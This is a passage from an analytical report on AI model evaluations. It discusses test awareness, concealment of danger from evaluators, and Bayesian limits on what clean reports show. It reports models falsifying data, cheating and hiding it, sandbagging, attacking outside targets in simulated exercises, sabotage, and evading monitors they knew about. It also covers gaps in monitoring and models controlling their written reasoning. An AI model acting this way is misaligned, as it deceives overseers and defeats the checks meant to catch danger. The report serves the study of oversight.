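| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's replay of its staff's coding tasks | Written reasoning | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's replay of its staff's coding tasks | Written reasoning | 9.6% |
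| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic's automated behavioural audit | Internal activity linked to a choice | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic's automated behavioural audit | Internal activity linked to a choice | 43% |

The developers' methods differ too much to compare their results, but within each method the newer model shows more awareness of being tested. On Anthropic's measure, Claude Opus 5 had scored 32%. Anthropic also found that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced this awareness significantly more often than earlier models.

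Test awareness can severely weaken a report's conclusions. Apollo had three days with a near-final version of Astra. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because Astra showed high rates of test awareness and the testing window was short, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. In the terms used here, Apollo judged the likelihood ratio of its clean result to be close to 1.

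Anthropic's results raise a similar problem. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model got the best scores of any model so far on the company's behavioural audit, which simulates thousands of scenarios. By Anthropic's own measure, awareness of being tested shaped a choice in 36% of the audit transcripts. Some of those choices may have been harmless, such as remarking that the scenario looked artificial. Discussing Mythos 5.2, cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

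### What awareness does to behaviour

A model can recognise a test and still behave exactly as it would otherwise. Anthropic's written principles for its Claude models include acting consistently whether or not they think they are being tested. The decision-maker therefore needs to know how awareness of a test changes the model's behaviour, which is harder to measure than the awareness itself.

OpenAI's replay of coding tasks is the most informative attempt to check for this in Astra. The company took 54,218 past tasks from its own staff, kept each conversation up to the last turn, and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each complete the conversation in a simulated workspace. A monitor graded any misbehaviour. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73, so Astra had 53% fewer. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had voiced awareness of being tested, Astra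 had about 57% fewer, so voiced awareness doesn't explain its better record.

Unvoiced awareness could still affect how the model behaves under test. OpenAI found that Astra tends to write shorter and less informative reasoning than Sol, so it may recognise tests without mentioning them. When a judge model had to pick the real transcript from a pair, it chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time. A perfect simulation would be chosen 50% of the time, so the replay was realistic but still distinguishable from real work.

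Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse. AISI gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra carried out simulated attacks on outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. In its reasoning, Astra frequently considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacked only because it had correctly concluded that the environment was simulated, the attacks are much weaker evidence of what it would do in reality. But AISI notes that in earlier security incidents, other developers' models exceeded their instructions after wrongly deciding that parts of their surroundings were simulated.

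Some researchers doubt that such tests reveal hidden aims at all. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a 2025 report in which AISI found that many studies of scheming (a model's covert pursuit of its own aims) relied on anecdotes, lacked control conditions and drew exaggerated conclusions. Researchers in the field replied that the criticism applied to only some of the work, as AISI had acknowledged. Apollo's comparison of samples with and without an incentive is the kind of control AISI asked for.

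A model that tries to game a test may fail. Forkast reports that in about 70% of samples from one of Apollo's sandbagging tests, a model was entirely wrong about what the test measured, so its strategy didn't work. Rates of awareness therefore don't show how often models succeed at concealment, which nobody has measured.

### The shared example with a model that conceals

In the shared example, two clean reports from independent evaluators lower the probability of danger from 20% to 1.2%. Suppose instead that 30% of dangerous models conceal the danger from every evaluator and always get a clean report. Each evaluator still catches 80% of the other dangerous models. A dangerous model then gets *n* clean reports in a row with probability

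0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2^*n*,

and a safe model gets them with probability 0.9^*n*. The last row of the table shows the result. The other rows replace the 30% with smaller shares.

| Share of dangerous models that conceal | 1 clean report | 2 clean reports | 3 clean reports | 4 clean reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 1.2% | 0.3% | 0.06% |
| 5% | 6.3% | 2.6% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 10% | 7.2% | 4.0% | 3.5% | 3.7% |
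| 30% | 10.9% | 9.2% | 9.5% | 10.3% |

If 30% of dangerous models conceal the danger during testing, no number of clean reports would justify release. The probability of danger never falls below 6.7%, the threshold for release when no more evidence is available, so it can't reach the 2% at which the decision-maker would otherwise release the model.

The third clean report slightly raises the probability that the model is dangerous. Each evaluator has a 10% chance of raising a false alarm on a safe model but never flags a concealing one, so a perfect record points more towards concealment as it gets longer. After 12 clean reports, the probability of danger would be 21%, higher than before any testing. *Too Good to Be True* (Gunn et al., 2016) describes the general effect. Even a small chance of a systematic failure makes high confidence hard to reach, and unanimous evidence can weaken the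 conclusion it seems to support.

By the same arithmetic, a flag after two clean reports would perversely lower the probability of danger from 9.2% to 6.5%. This happens because the example assumes that concealing models never trigger even a false alarm, so a flag proves that the model isn't concealing anything. Nobody should release a model because an evaluator flagged it. The assumption is questionable, and if concealing models trigger false alarms as often as safe models do, the probability is 10.2%, 7.7% and 7.1% after one, two and three clean reports, and a flag raises it as usual. The third clean report then no longer raises the probability, but further clean reports still can't lower it below 7.0%, so it never reaches 2%.

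The 30% is also an assumption. Two clean reports are still enough for release if fewer than about 2.7% of dangerous models conceal, but no number is enough if more than about 5% do. The decision therefore depends on a small difference in a rate that ordinary tests can't measure, because a model that conceals perfectly produces the same results as a safe one.

METR reasoned similarly about GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported this, because it suggested the company would also notice something worse. METR could become more worried if later models looked much cleaner, because those models might have learned to evade detection. It added that a traditional evaluation before release can't settle whether they have, because finding out requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

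### Evidence of a different kind

New tools can help when evaluators miss the same danger because they share tools. But if they miss it because the model behaves differently under test, an evaluator with new tools will miss it too, as long as the model can recognise the new tests. The next evaluator should therefore use evidence that doesn't depend on how the model behaves in a test.

Suppose that after two clean reports, the decision-maker calls an evaluator that catches 60% of dangerous models, whether or not they conceal, with a false-alarm rate of 10%. A clean report from it would lower the probability of danger from 9.2% to 4.3%. With the losses used earlier, calling this evaluator would reduce the expected loss by 0.30, nearly twice its cost of 0.16. Calling a third ordinary evaluator would barely reduce the expected loss, even though that evaluator catches 80% of dangerous models that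 don't conceal.

Training records are one possible source of evidence. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes examining whether training may suppress the evidence of worse misalignment. For example, if a developer had penalised a model for writing down suspicious reasoning, the absence of such reasoning would mean little. METR counted it in OpenAI's favour that it had avoided training GPT-5.6 Sol in this way.

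Anthropic's readings of internal activity are another source of evidence, because they can detect awareness of being tested that the model never puts into words. They could also support an experiment in which an evaluator suppresses this awareness, if that is possible, and repeats the test. The difference in behaviour would directly measure the effect that cheema wants Anthropic to report.

Records of what models do outside staged scenarios have already changed one risk estimate. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, some of which had reached real companies' systems. Three weeks later, Opus 5.5 achieved its record scores on the behavioural audit, but Anthropic's *System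 Card* (2026) for that model kept the estimate at "low". Anthropic evidently did not think the audit outweighed the incidents.

By early November 2026, METR's *Updates* listed two evaluations of unreleased models that year, four reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, and two exercises that tested how well developers monitor their own AI agents. For its evaluation of Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had ten business days of access and ran five tasks to judge how much the model could speed up AI research. It did not try to assess alignment, so its report is not evidence that the model conceals nothing.

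### Weaknesses of the new evidence

A model's written reasoning is becoming less reliable as a source. OpenAI tested whether its models could follow instructions about how to write their reasoning. In passages of similar length, GPT-5.5 did so 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. Astra is also less likely to write down incriminating information. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning for a complex task inside unrelated text, so written reasoning should still be useful where a harmful act needs a lot of planning.

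Readings of internal activity avoid this problem but depend on interpretation. An investigator has to decide what a pattern of activity means, and a judge has to decide whether it influenced a choice. An AI judge may share blind spots with the model it is judging. cheema also complains that confusing wording and incomplete results make Anthropic's figures hard to interpret.

Monitoring of internal use can miss things too. OpenAI instructed Astra to carry out covert sabotage in a replica of some of the company's systems. A specialised monitor that could see the model's reasoning and actions caught nearly all of it, but the system OpenAI uses in practice sometimes gave the sabotage too low a priority to alert the security team. In some other tests, Astra tried to evade monitoring merely because it knew about the monitor. A model can therefore come to recognise internal use as another test.

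Outside evaluators usually depend on the developer for all this evidence, so the developer may be able to select what they see even when the model can't stage it. What evaluators may see and publish varies with the agreement. In METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that relied on non-public information. OpenAI's review did not lead METR to change its conclusions, but METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

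Some of the evidence also arrives late. To observe internal use, a developer has to let its staff use a model that may be dangerous, and the most informative records may come from public use after release. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) proves that a stricter test alone cannot limit harmful behaviour that begins only after testing ends, but that continued observation can if someone is able to withdraw the approval. A developer that releases a model in stages and keeps the power to recall it would therefore depend less on the model's test results.
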